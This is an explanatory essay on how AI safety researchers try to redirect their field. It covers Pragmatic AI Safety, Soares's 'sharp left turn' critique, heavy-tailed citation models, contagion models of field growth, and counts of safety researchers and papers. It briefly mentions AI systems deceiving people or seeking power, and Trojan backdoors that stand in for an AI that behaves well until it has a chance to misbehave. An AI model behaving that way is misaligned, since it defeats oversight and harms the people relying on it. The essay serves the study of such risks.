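# How AI safety research can seek outsized impact by shifting its field

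## What a field-level shift is and why AI safety researchers seek one

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems, including ones far more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Most work on a question of their own, such as why a model gives false answers or how an attacker gets past its safeguards. Some also want to change what other researchers work on, because they expect that to reduce risk more than any result they could produce themselves. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for this aim in Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 sequence of online posts.

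### The field and its research agendas

These harms vary greatly. The most severe are the concern of AI existential safety, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines as preventing AI from posing risks comparable in moral significance to human extinction, or worse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour. Alignment research aims to make the systems themselves less hazardous, for instance less inclined to deceive people or seek power. Systemic safety research addresses dangers in a system's surroundings, such as malicious users and poor judgement among the people in charge.

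Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams. Non-profits and university groups do much of the rest of the research. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, 2022) listed two dozen groups and projects on the technical side of the field, several with five people or fewer. None was a government body. Governments joined later. In 2023, the United Kingdom opened what is now its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

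Each group has a research agenda, a set of linked problems and methods that it pursues towards a stated goal. An agenda can be narrow or address a whole discipline. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit with three researchers on the problem, wanted to train one model to report truthfully what another "believes" about the world, so that people could catch deception early. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented four problems as ready for research and offered them to anyone in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

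### Three kinds of shift

A field-level shift is a lasting change in what many researchers in a field work on, how they work, or what they count as progress. A change of direction at one laboratory does not qualify, nor does a fashion that fades. Some fashions in machine learning last for years, however, so it may take that long to tell one from a lasting shift.

A change of topic is the easiest to see. By Hendrycks and Woodside's account, the AI safety community long put a very large share of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Far more of that effort later went into other deep learning systems, such as language models. (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers.)

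When a field changes its method, its question stays the same. In the 1980s, computer vision researchers were already trying to write programs that recognise objects in images, using geometry, probabilistic modelling and optimisation. Most switched to deep learning after the neural network AlexNet succeeded in 2012.

A change in the standard of evidence alters what a field accepts as finished work. Engineers who investigated industrial accidents used to look for a root cause, the one failure that set off the chain of events. Contemporary hazard analysis, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it, looks for many contributing factors, including management and safety culture. By this standard, an investigation that identifies only a broken valve is incomplete.

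The distinction matters to anyone hoping to cause a shift, because one kind can happen without the others. If a thousand researchers take up safety as a topic but reviewers still reward only higher accuracy, the standard of evidence has not changed.

### The argument of Pragmatic AI Safety

Hendrycks and Woodside began by observing that safety research had not kept pace with AI capabilities (the general abilities of AI systems). AlexNet's developers had trained it on two graphics processors, and ten years later companies trained their best models on thousands. Safety research also had far fewer people. Larsen and Lifland estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and that DeepMind's alignment teams had 20 to 25 people in a company of more than a thousand. A safety researcher may well suspect that individual effort makes no difference against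 this trend.

Hendrycks and Woodside thought that expanding the safety research of the day would not solve this problem. Theoretical work on hypothetical future systems had not settled which questions to ask, so newcomers had little to work on. Work on real models inside companies had concrete problems and quick feedback, but it often improved the models' general abilities too, so having thousands of researchers do it might bring dangerous systems sooner. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore proposed adding an approach to the existing ones, based on three commitments: follow the working habits of machine learning research, avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety, and attend to the social system around the technology as well as to the technology.

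The case for seeking a field-level shift rests mainly on the first of these. On this account, machine learning researchers are unusually good at solving a technical problem once somebody has defined it, broken it into tractable parts and supplied a way to measure progress. A small group that defines problems this way can set a much larger group to work on them. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks wrote that the problems needed thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine learning community should work on safety. He added that the discussion could not stay inside effective altruism, the small movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, from which many safety researchers came.

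Hendrycks and Woodside argued against simply hiring people to work on AI safety, on the grounds that the best researchers care more about interesting problems than about money. They pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, had all kept academic posts when industry would have paid more. Three famous examples are weak evidence about a whole profession, but the claim explains how the pair tried to recruit researchers. In their fifth post, they say that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A reader could work on one of the paper's problems for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

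The two concede that this has drawbacks. People who do not share the original goal may steer an agenda away from it, and researchers who once shared it may come to care about the proxy. Someone who still has the goal in mind must keep checking that the work is relevant.

### Direct and diffuse impact

Hendrycks and Woodside use "direct impact" for an effect produced by a simple, short and deterministic causal chain, such as when a researcher finds and repairs a flaw and the system stops failing in that way. Diffuse impact works through conditions that many people share. These include whether a field's culture treats safety as serious engineering or as science fiction, whether its incentives reward safety papers, and whether universities train enough people to staff a safety team. Each of these conditions affects how likely accidents are, though none prevents a particular accident.

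Hendrycks and Mazeika make the same case in an academic paper. They object to the demand that every safety project show a direct link to a specific failure, because it excludes feedback loops and joint causes. Their main example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system encountered in training. Its direct benefit is to warn operators, who can then switch to a fail-safe. But the research also gives the field a concrete, measurable problem and makes a safety feature easier for later designers to include. And if legislators ever need to act quickly in a crisis, they will have a method mature enough to write into regulation.

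Hendrycks and Woodside use analogies to support the claim that diffuse impact is large. Rising national wealth lowers child mortality, although nobody can credit it with the survival of a particular child, and smoking causes cancer, although many smokers never get it. Researchers established those links by comparing many countries and many smokers. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that no such comparison is possible for existential risk from AI, because nobody could observe anything after an existential catastrophe. They rely instead on factors that have mattered in other dangerous industries, especially safety culture, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson ranks as the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Her experience is with organisations that design and run hazardous technology. A research community has no operator or common management, so her conclusion applies less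 directly to it, but it is still some evidence.

A long causal path is also easy to invent, since people can claim that almost any project improves a culture. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that researchers still need to understand some causal link, however indirect, between the work and the risk, and they reject the idea that everything labeled as safety deserves support.

### The case for attacking the hard problem itself

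Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for mathematical work on alignment, saw a different problem with the field in the same year. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he complained that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges he considered most central and unavoidable. He had in mind the problem of getting an AI system to pursue any chosen goal at all. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, but the good behaviour that training produced will not, a change he calls the sharp left turn. His example is a machine meant to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a simple concept and the task involves no subtle ethics, yet nobody knows how to build a system that would still pursue that goal after such a change.

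In a second post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) considered whether each of about a dozen proposals would solve this problem if it succeeded. He thought most would not. He wrote most of the exchanges himself, with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, so the post is better evidence of his own standard than of their plans. The proposal most relevant to field-level influence is cooperation between AI companies, which he supports and thinks would relieve time pressure. But he argues that somebody must still know how to build a safe system, and that the people in charge must be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. These requirements largely apply to a field that cares about safety as well.

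A sharper version of the worry is that recruitment dilutes the field. Soares describes newcomers who study some local feature of current models, call it alignment and conclude that alignment is easy. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks leads, organised a contest to detect Trojans, hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave on a few special inputs. The Trojans were a stand-in for an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise. Larsen and Lifland worried that contestants would look for whatever wins now, without considering whether it would work on much more capable systems. They nevertheless call engaging the wider machine learning community "robustly good".

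Soares also wants the field to shift, by moving effort to different problems. He says that a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, each able to solve much of the problem if it worked, would give him hope even if he doubted every one of them. He disagrees with Hendrycks and Woodside about whether the problems a large community can work on today resemble the one that matters. They think that complex systems that work grow out of simpler ones that worked, and that research which starts from a hypothetical superintelligence gets almost no feedback. Soares replies, in effect, that we will see little advance warning of the sharp left turn in current models, so we can learn little about it from success on them. Neither side could settle this in 2022. But if Soares is even partly right, the number of newcomers alone is a poor measure of success, and a person who hopes to redirect a field also has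 to influence which problems they choose, which is harder than attracting them.

### Why counterfactual impact is hard to measure

If a field shifts for the better, the credit a contributor should claim depends on their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their contribution. One can at least guess at this for a repaired flaw. It is harder to estimate for a whole field, because there is no version of the field without the contribution to compare it with.

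Much of the difficulty is about timing. If nobody had urged safety researchers to leave reinforcement learning for deep learning, many would probably have moved anyway, since most of machine learning was already there and language models were becoming hard to ignore. An early advocate can take credit for making the move happen sooner. As a rough model, if a contribution makes *N* researchers arrive *T* years earlier than they otherwise would have, it adds about *N* × *T* researcher-years. With invented figures, 200 researchers arriving two years early add 400 researcher-years. Counting everything those 200 do over the following decade would wrongly give 2,000. Even 400 is too generous, because the researchers would otherwise have spent those two years on other work, which might have been useful.

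Hendrycks and Woodside say that starting progress on a safety measure earlier would have clear counterfactual impact. The direction of that impact may be clear, but its size depends on *T*, which nobody observes.

Credit for a shift is harder to assign when the shift has joint causes. If a shift needed a dataset, a funder and a conference workshop, the counterfactual impact of each is the entire shift, and the three impacts add up to three times what happened. If either of two datasets would have been enough, the shift would still have occurred without one of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the field would not have moved without at least one.

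Evaluators often lack even a record of who was working on what before a shift. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of active research, opens by complaining that existing maps of the field are mostly out of date and that there is no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why. Without such a record, evaluators fall back on counting papers and citations afterwards, which can show that the field shifted but is poor evidence of who caused the shift.

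## Why a few contributions account for most research impact

Citations are very unevenly distributed. Hendrycks and Woodside counted them for 5,155 papers from 2016 at twelve conferences in machine learning and neighbouring fields. The top 1% of papers received 52.7% of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%. The paper that introduced the Adam training method received 11.6%. Citations are similarly concentrated among researchers. Of 26,381 researchers who led at least one paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the whole group's citations for papers they had led.

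Research impact has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that most of the value of research comes from the tail, and they advise researchers to learn how people get there. The value of this advice depends on what produces the tail. If the cause is large differences in ability, a field gains most by finding its few most capable people, but if it is early luck, many others could have done as well in the same position.

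### Sums, products and Shockley's eight hurdles

When a result is the sum of many independent influences and none of them dominates, high and low values mostly cancel, so most results lie near the average. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum approaches the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, as the number of influences grows. Adult height roughly follows this curve, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

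Now suppose that the influences multiply. For *n* positive factors, the result is

*Y* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *Y* = log *x*₁ + log *x*₂ + … + log *x*ₙ

The theorem now applies to log *Y*, which tends to a normal distribution. A quantity whose logarithm is normal has a lognormal distribution. Equal steps in the logarithm correspond to equal ratios in the quantity. If somebody one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the middle produces three times the median output, somebody two above produces nine times the median, and somebody three above produces 27 times. People one, two and three standard deviations below the middle produce a third, a ninth and a 27th of the median. Low values therefore crowd together near zero, while high values are spread widely. *The fair reward problem* (2019) draws the same contrast between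 additive and multiplicative forces.

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive people in research laboratories published up to a hundred times as much as the least productive, and that the logarithm of publication rates across staff followed a normal distribution. One of his samples had only 88 research staff, from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States.

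The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes his explanation, in which a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with requested changes. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. A researcher who is 50% better than average at every hurdle is therefore about 25.6 times as productive (1.5⁸). The table compares this with the result if the factors were added instead, with an average researcher scoring 1 on each.

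| Researcher | Mean of the eight factors | Product of the eight factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% better than average on all eight | 1.5 | 25.6 |
| Four times the average on one, average on the rest | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 50% better on seven, at 5% of the average on the eighth | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The last row shows a distinctive feature of multiplicative processes, which is that one factor near zero makes the whole product small. A researcher with excellent ideas who almost never finishes a manuscript publishes less than an average colleague.

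Shockley's hurdles produce large differences in productivity only if most people often fail at them. A chance of success cannot exceed 100%, so nobody can be 50% better than an average of 90%. If average researchers cleared each hurdle 90% of the time, a perfect one would be only 2.3 times as productive.

### How early citations attract later ones

In the second mechanism, preferential attachment, whoever already has more gains more, even when everyone has equal ability. The sociologist Robert Merton described its operation in science in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Derek de Solla Price turned it into a mathematical theory of citations in 1976, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied the same rule to networks in general in 1999.

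The rule is that a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Taken literally, this would leave an uncited paper uncited for ever, so the models give each newcomer a starting weight. In Barabási and Albert's version, translated into papers, each new paper cites *m* older ones, and a paper's count *k* includes both the references it makes and the citations it receives. Once the field has *t* papers, the counts add up to 2*mt*, because every citation adds one to the count of two papers. The next paper makes *m* citations, so a paper with count *k* gains on average

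*m* × *k* / (2*mt*) = *k* / (2*t*)

Growth at this rate makes *k* increase with the square root of *t*. A paper that appeared when the field had *s* papers therefore has a count of about

*k* = *m* × √(*t*/*s*)

A paper from the time when the field was a hundredth of its present size has ten times the count of one that has just appeared. The formula also gives the distribution. Only papers that appeared before *s* = *t* × (*m*/*k*)² have a count above *k*, and they make up a fraction (*m*/*k*)² of the field. Doubling *k* cuts that fraction to a quarter, however large *k* already is. This is a power law. (The share of papers with a count of exactly *k* falls roughly as 1/*k*³, and other starting weights give other exponents.)

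Citations can concentrate on a few papers even if researchers don't particularly admire them. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) cites his earlier work with Vwani Roychowdhury on misprints in references. Because the same misprints recurred across many papers, they estimated that scientists copy about 80% of citations from other papers' reference lists. If an author picks a few papers at random and copies some of their references, a paper that already appears in many lists is more likely to be cited again. About 400 papers cited an article that did not exist because their authors forgot to delete a sample reference from a publisher's template.

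The basic model exaggerates the advantage of age. Its most cited papers are the old ones, and its papers of the same age vary too little in citations, since real ones vary enormously. Simkin and Roychowdhury came closer to real citation patterns by having authors copy references only from recent papers, which lets an early lead among papers from the same year grow quickly.

We can't tell the two mechanisms apart by the shape of the distribution. Many skills can produce a lognormal, but accumulated advantage can produce either a power law or a lognormal. If a researcher's standing grows by a random percentage each year, standing after twenty years is the product of twenty yearly factors, which also tends to a lognormal. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) reports that a lognormal describes researchers' productivity much better than a power law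 does, and notes that this is consistent with cumulative advantage. The shape is also not always clear. In *Publish or perish*, which covers more than three million authors in the INSPEC database, a lognormal and two power laws joined together both fit the authors' output well. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) uses a lognormal with a power-law tail. Simkin notes that a lognormal will always fit better than a power law because it has an extra parameter to adjust.

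### Separating luck from skill

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) followed whole careers instead of a single distribution. Its main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with ten or more papers and at least one every five years. It measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it had ten years after publication.

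They found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. To test it, they shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers without changing the dates. The shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper within about 20 years of their first, but the number of papers they published each year explains this.

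Luck alone could not explain the rest of the data, however. If every paper drew its impact from the same distribution, the physicists with the most cited papers would not also have such consistently well-cited other papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed the Q model:

citations = *Q* × *p*

Each scientist has a *Q* that stays the same throughout their career. The luck term *p* varies from paper to paper, and all scientists draw it from the same distribution. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for *Q*. One standard deviation of good luck thus multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.6, and one standard deviation of *Q* by about 1.6.

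For a single paper, luck accounts for about 82% of the variance that luck and *Q* together produce. But luck, unlike *Q*, averages out over many papers. Over 20 papers, the variance of average luck falls to 0.93/20, or about 0.05, so *Q* accounts for about 82% of the variance in a scientist's average. People who stress luck are usually thinking of one success, and people who stress lasting differences are usually thinking of a career, so both can be right. The sample leaves out everyone who quit early, so *Q* may vary more among people who start in science than among the scientists sampled.

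*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the same model outside science. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that impact varies within a career, with a person's best works coming close together in a streak that can begin at any point.

Sinatra and colleagues describe *Q* as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project. They concede that they do not know where it comes from, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected education or institution. Simkin produced a similar pattern in a simulation where scientists did not differ in talent. He gave 1,000 simulated scientists 25 papers each and assigned their initial citations at random. In later rounds, the chance that somebody copied a citation depended on the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or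 more of the 25 most cited papers. Simkin calculates that the probability of this under pure chance is 0.2%. An observer who saw only the results could easily have mistaken those scientists for the most talented.

A better test compares similar people whom chance has put in different positions. Funders often rank applications and draw a line, and applicants just above it should be about as good as those just below. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports that Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found in 2018 that applicants just above the line accumulated more than twice as much later funding as those just below. Ability is a poor explanation for so large a gap between such similar applicants, so the first grant probably helped to bring in the others. This comparison measures funding, though, and better-funded researchers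 do not necessarily do better work.

Ibrahim and Zaki also cite experiments on cultural markets by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in which the size of a hit was unpredictable even with quality held fixed. Research impact may also be unpredictable in this way. Scientists can check results more objectively than audiences can judge cultural works, but the copied misprints suggest that they often do not check.

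In their own study, Ibrahim and Zaki looked at programmers who publish open-source software packages. They measured impact by how many other packages came to depend on a programmer's work, and compared the impact of works far apart in the same career. A permanent advantage, whether skill or position, would keep even distant works similar in impact, while momentum from one success would fade. In about 14,000 careers, the permanent part accounted for about a fifth of the persistence in impact and momentum for the rest. Software differs from science, but the method addresses the right question, and the result suggests that a good recent record partly reflects a temporary boost.

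Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge the Matthew effect but still think ability matters a great deal. Among researchers who led their first paper at a top conference in 2015, they found that the logarithm of citations to papers from 2016 and 2017 had a correlation of 0.55 with the same measure for papers from 2018 to 2020. This is good evidence against pure chance, but it can't separate skill from position, because a researcher who did well in 2016 may have had better students and more computing power by 2018. They sensibly suggest dividing a researcher's achievements by the resources available, but nobody has a full record of those resources.

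An employer can use a candidate's track record to predict their next few papers without knowing how much of that record came from the candidate's position. A funder who wants to know whether the same money would have done as much for somebody else does need to know this.

### Choosing people and starting well

Hendrycks and Woodside conclude from the multiplicative model that nobody should select researchers on a single quality such as intelligence or programming skill. They would also consider time, drive, research taste, creativity, collaborators and access to computing hardware. If these do multiply, the advice is right, because an outstanding score on one cannot make up for a near-zero on another. However, they offer no measurements showing that this list predicts impact. They also say that taste, drive and creativity take a long time to judge and often show only in a long track record.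 The Q model gives an idea of how long, since the error in an estimate of *Q* drops below 10% only after about 20 papers, which is more than most applicants for a first research post have.

Another limit, which readers of the post on Shockley pointed out, is that researchers can cover for each other. If the researcher in the last row of the table works with a colleague who is average at everything, and each hurdle goes to whoever is better at it, the pair scores 1.5⁷, or about 17. Alone, they score 0.9 and 1. A weakness that would ruin a solitary researcher's output may hardly matter in a team, so recruiters should ask what the team lacks. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly say that a team of mathematics olympiad medallists may be worth less than one with varied backgrounds.

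Preferential attachment is the basis for the advice that doing very well early in a career helps a lot. The comparison of narrow winners and losers supports this advice for funding, but the physicists' papers do not. Sinatra and colleagues saw no rise in citations to a physicist's other papers after the most cited one, which could come at any point. John Fenn did the work for his 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Researchers with early impact were, however, slightly more likely to stay in academia. An early failure can therefore end a career, but this evidence gives those who stay no reason to expect worse papers afterwards. Since nobody chooses to do badly early on, the finding may be more useful to employers and funders, who could give one weak early result little weight.

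### Entering a field early

Hendrycks and Woodside apply the same reasoning to whole fields. Research influences later research, so early work has longer to compound. They present this as a case of preferential attachment. In the model above, a paper that appears when a field has 100 papers ends up with twice the count of one that appears when it has 400.

That is a stronger reason for an ambitious person to enter early than for society to want them to. If the early paper only collects citations that a similar paper would have received a year later, the field benefits only by getting the result a year sooner. A change of method is also more likely to make early work obsolete.

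Their stronger argument is that a safety problem has to go through several stages in order: somebody notices it, then others clarify it, find a way to measure it, propose solutions, and test and refine them. Hendrycks and Woodside cite Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, for the point that early action suits tasks with many successive stages. Adding people later does not fully make up for a late start, since they cannot test a solution before it exists. Testing can also be slow. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the flaw.

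Hendrycks and Woodside support the case by citing a figure that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. The passage is adapted from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and the figure comes from a report that Frola and Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense. Hendrycks and Woodside do not explain how Frola and Miller counted decisions or judged which were critical.

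The figure is about engineering projects, in which a team makes basic choices that later become hard to undo. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of the internet, which began as an academic tool without much thought for security, and decades of patches have not fully fixed that. A research field has no single design, so if its first researchers choose badly, others can ignore them and start again, although a bad habit may persist for a while. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody should join AI safety research this year or in three years. It does suggest that a safety method is worth more if it is ready before engineers settle the design of the system that needs it, however old the field is by then.

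### From citations to safety impact

All this evidence is about papers, citations, funding or software, and none of it measures how much anyone reduced the risk from AI. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that influence on other researchers is not the same as value, but they use citations because no better measure covers thousands of people.

Citations can have a heavier tail than the ability behind them. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the hypothetical example of a field where everyone cites whichever paper already has the most citations. A slightly better paper could then end up with a hundred times as many citations as the others. Simkin checked a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists and found only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's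 Last Theorem, was missing. But under 1% of mathematicians are on the list, compared with 27% of the prize winners, so citations do reflect merit to some extent.

Some evidence of a heavy tail does not rely on citations. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. They inferred from the answers how productive each professor expected to be. They estimated that a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th within a broad field, and about 29 times as productive within narrower fields. They treat these figures as plausible upper bounds, since people were answering hypothetical questions about themselves. They also cannot tell whether the differences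 reflect fixed ability or accumulated advantage.

The impact of safety research may well be heavy-tailed too. To reduce risk, a piece of work has to address a danger that turns out to be real, succeed technically, and reach developers who use it, and these factors plausibly multiply. But the researchers with the most impact are not necessarily the most cited. Suppose that a paper's safety impact is its citations multiplied by its relevance to catastrophic risk, and that relevance varies as much as citations on a logarithmic scale but is unrelated to them. Safety impact would then have an even heavier tail than citations, yet citations would explain only half the variance in its logarithm. Impact can also be negative if a paper makes AI systems more capable without making them safer, but the paper's citations still add to its author's total.

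## How research fields grow and concentrate, and what AI safety's record shows

A research field grows when people doing other work take up its questions. Several scholars have modelled this growth with equations from epidemiology, assuming that researchers pick up a topic from others who already work on it. If AI safety grows this way, putting newcomers in touch with established researchers should help expand it, but this may achieve little if the field grows mainly because of money or alarming news.

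### The contact model

Historians know in unusual detail how physicists took up Feynman diagrams, drawings that help them keep track of the many terms in a calculation about particles. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted several contact models to this case. One of the simpler ones divides physicists into three groups. Susceptible physicists (*S*) could use the diagrams but have not met them, exposed physicists (*E*) are learning them, and active physicists (*I*, for "infected") publish with them. The groups change at these yearly rates:

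change in *S* = Λ − *βSI*/*N* − *μS*

change in *E* = *βSI*/*N* − *εE* − *μE*

change in *I* = *εE* − *μI*

Λ is the number of newcomers, such as new graduate students, who arrive each year, and *N* is the total of the three groups. An active physicist would win over *β* people a year if everyone else were susceptible. The factor *S*/*N* lowers this number, because nobody can win over a colleague who already knows the diagrams. Training takes 1/*ε* years on average, and people leave each group at the rate *μ*.

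To find the condition for growth, imagine one active physicist among people who are nearly all susceptible. This physicist stays active for 1/*μ* years on average and so wins over *β*/*μ* people. Some of them leave before they finish training, and the fraction that finishes is *ε*/(*ε* + *μ*). The average number of new active physicists that each active one produces, known as the basic reproductive number, is therefore

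*R*₀ = (*β*/*μ*) × *ε*/(*ε* + *μ*)

The idea spreads if *R*₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as susceptible people become scarce. This gives the curve an S shape, unless enough newcomers arrive to keep it rising.

In the best fit for the United States, *β* is 1.04, *ε* is 0.257 and *μ* is 0.025, so *R*₀ is about 38. In this fit, an active physicist wins over about one person a year but can keep doing so for 40 years. The 40 years is not a reliable estimate, because the data cover only six years and 0.025 is the lowest value of *μ* that Bettencourt and colleagues allowed. If *μ* were twice as high and nothing else changed, *R*₀ would be about 17.

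The team counted users of the diagrams by searching the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page. The best fits missed the true count by an average of fewer than two authors per data point. A more elaborate model fits the American data even better. It adds sceptics, such as Lev Landau, who did not allow discussion of the diagrams in his Moscow seminar, and it lets repeated contact speed up training. But it has more adjustable numbers, which tend to improve a fit whether or not the additions are realistic.

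In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) fitted a similar model to six more fields: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The fits were again close. *R*₀ ranged from 1.9 for prions to 64 for inflation. For most fields, they attribute the high values to how long a researcher can pass an idea on.

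They also found that, in each field, the number of new papers in a year was proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power α, which ranged from 0.78 for prions to 1.37 for quantum computing. When the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, depending on the field.

### Why a close fit does not prove contact

The model has many adjustable parameters, most of which nobody observes directly. Versions with an *R*₀ of 12, 18 and 38 all fit the American data on Feynman diagrams fairly well. For Japan, the three-group version estimates that training took about five months on average, although most of the authors were graduate students who had trained for years. In the 2008 study, the model fit quantum computing well only after the team let the supply of susceptible researchers start growing in 1990. Bettencourt and colleagues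 say they would need other data, such as records of doctoral theses, to tell whether a field grew by bringing in new people or converting people who were already there.

Exponential growth is especially weak evidence that researchers influence one another. Early in the simplest contact model, which has no training stage, the number of active researchers grows exponentially at the rate *β* − *μ*. But the number would also grow exponentially, at the rate *g*, if researchers had no influence on one another and a funder whose budget grew at the rate *g* hired as many as it could afford at a fixed salary. A headcount measures how fast the field is growing, but it doesn't show which of these processes is causing the growth.

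An S-shaped curve doesn't prove that people influenced each other through contact either. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, point out that if a product's price falls steadily and buyers differ in what they will pay, sales follow an S-curve even if buyers never talk to each other. If AI systems became steadily more alarming and researchers differed in how alarmed they had to be before switching to safety, the number who switched would follow an S-curve too.

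Van den Bulte and Lilien reexamined a famous case of supposed contagion, the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among 125 doctors in four Illinois cities in the 1950s. The original researchers had credited the doctors' social networks. But the first manufacturer had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the country in the first year, and when Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising data, the contagion effect disappeared. A later analysis, which allowed for differences between cities and over time, again found that doctors' networks contributed. The doctors' own accounts suggest that both advertising and networks played a part. Only 10% named a colleague as their first source of information, but 28% named one as their last source before adopting the drug, more than named any other source.

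People also choose their contacts. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two hypothetical students who become friends because both were recently injured. The injuries also change their weights, so an observer might conclude that one student had influenced the other's weight. Similarly, two doctoral students who already worry about AI may join the same laboratory and then both work on safety, although neither persuaded the other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that data on who knows whom and who does what generally can't separate influence from the choice of similar contacts without strong assumptions.

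The evidence that personal contact mattered for Feynman diagrams is historical. David Kaiser, one of the team, used letters, lecture notes and interviews to trace who learned the diagrams from whom. He knew of only one case in which physicists learned them well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Contact may matter less in AI safety, since a student can now learn a great deal from free courses and code online.

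### How many people work on AI safety

In 2022, the equivalent of about 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy. By 2025, those numbers had grown to about 600 and 500. The same person made the estimates for both years by listing the known organisations, estimating how many people at each worked on safety, and adding up the results. The technical headcount doubled in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. From 2010 to 2025, an exponential curve with growth of 21% a year fits the technical headcount best, while a straight line fits the non-technical headcount well.

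The total is rough. The technical list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley 10 people, but a member of the centre said it had about 18. He added that the list omits several Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without using the label. Other errors inflate the total. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and a member of a Cambridge centre on the non-technical list said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant questions. The headcount is best read as an estimate of how many people work at organisations known for AI safety. It probably misses many people outside them, and it can't show whether their number grew faster or slower.

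### Safety's share of conference papers

Conference papers also come from researchers outside these organisations. A second count, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model classified each paper as AI safety or one of three other classes, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
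| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share grew about 25-fold in seven years. The last row leaves out NeurIPS 2026, which hasn't happened yet, but this should not distort it much because the three conferences have had similar shares.

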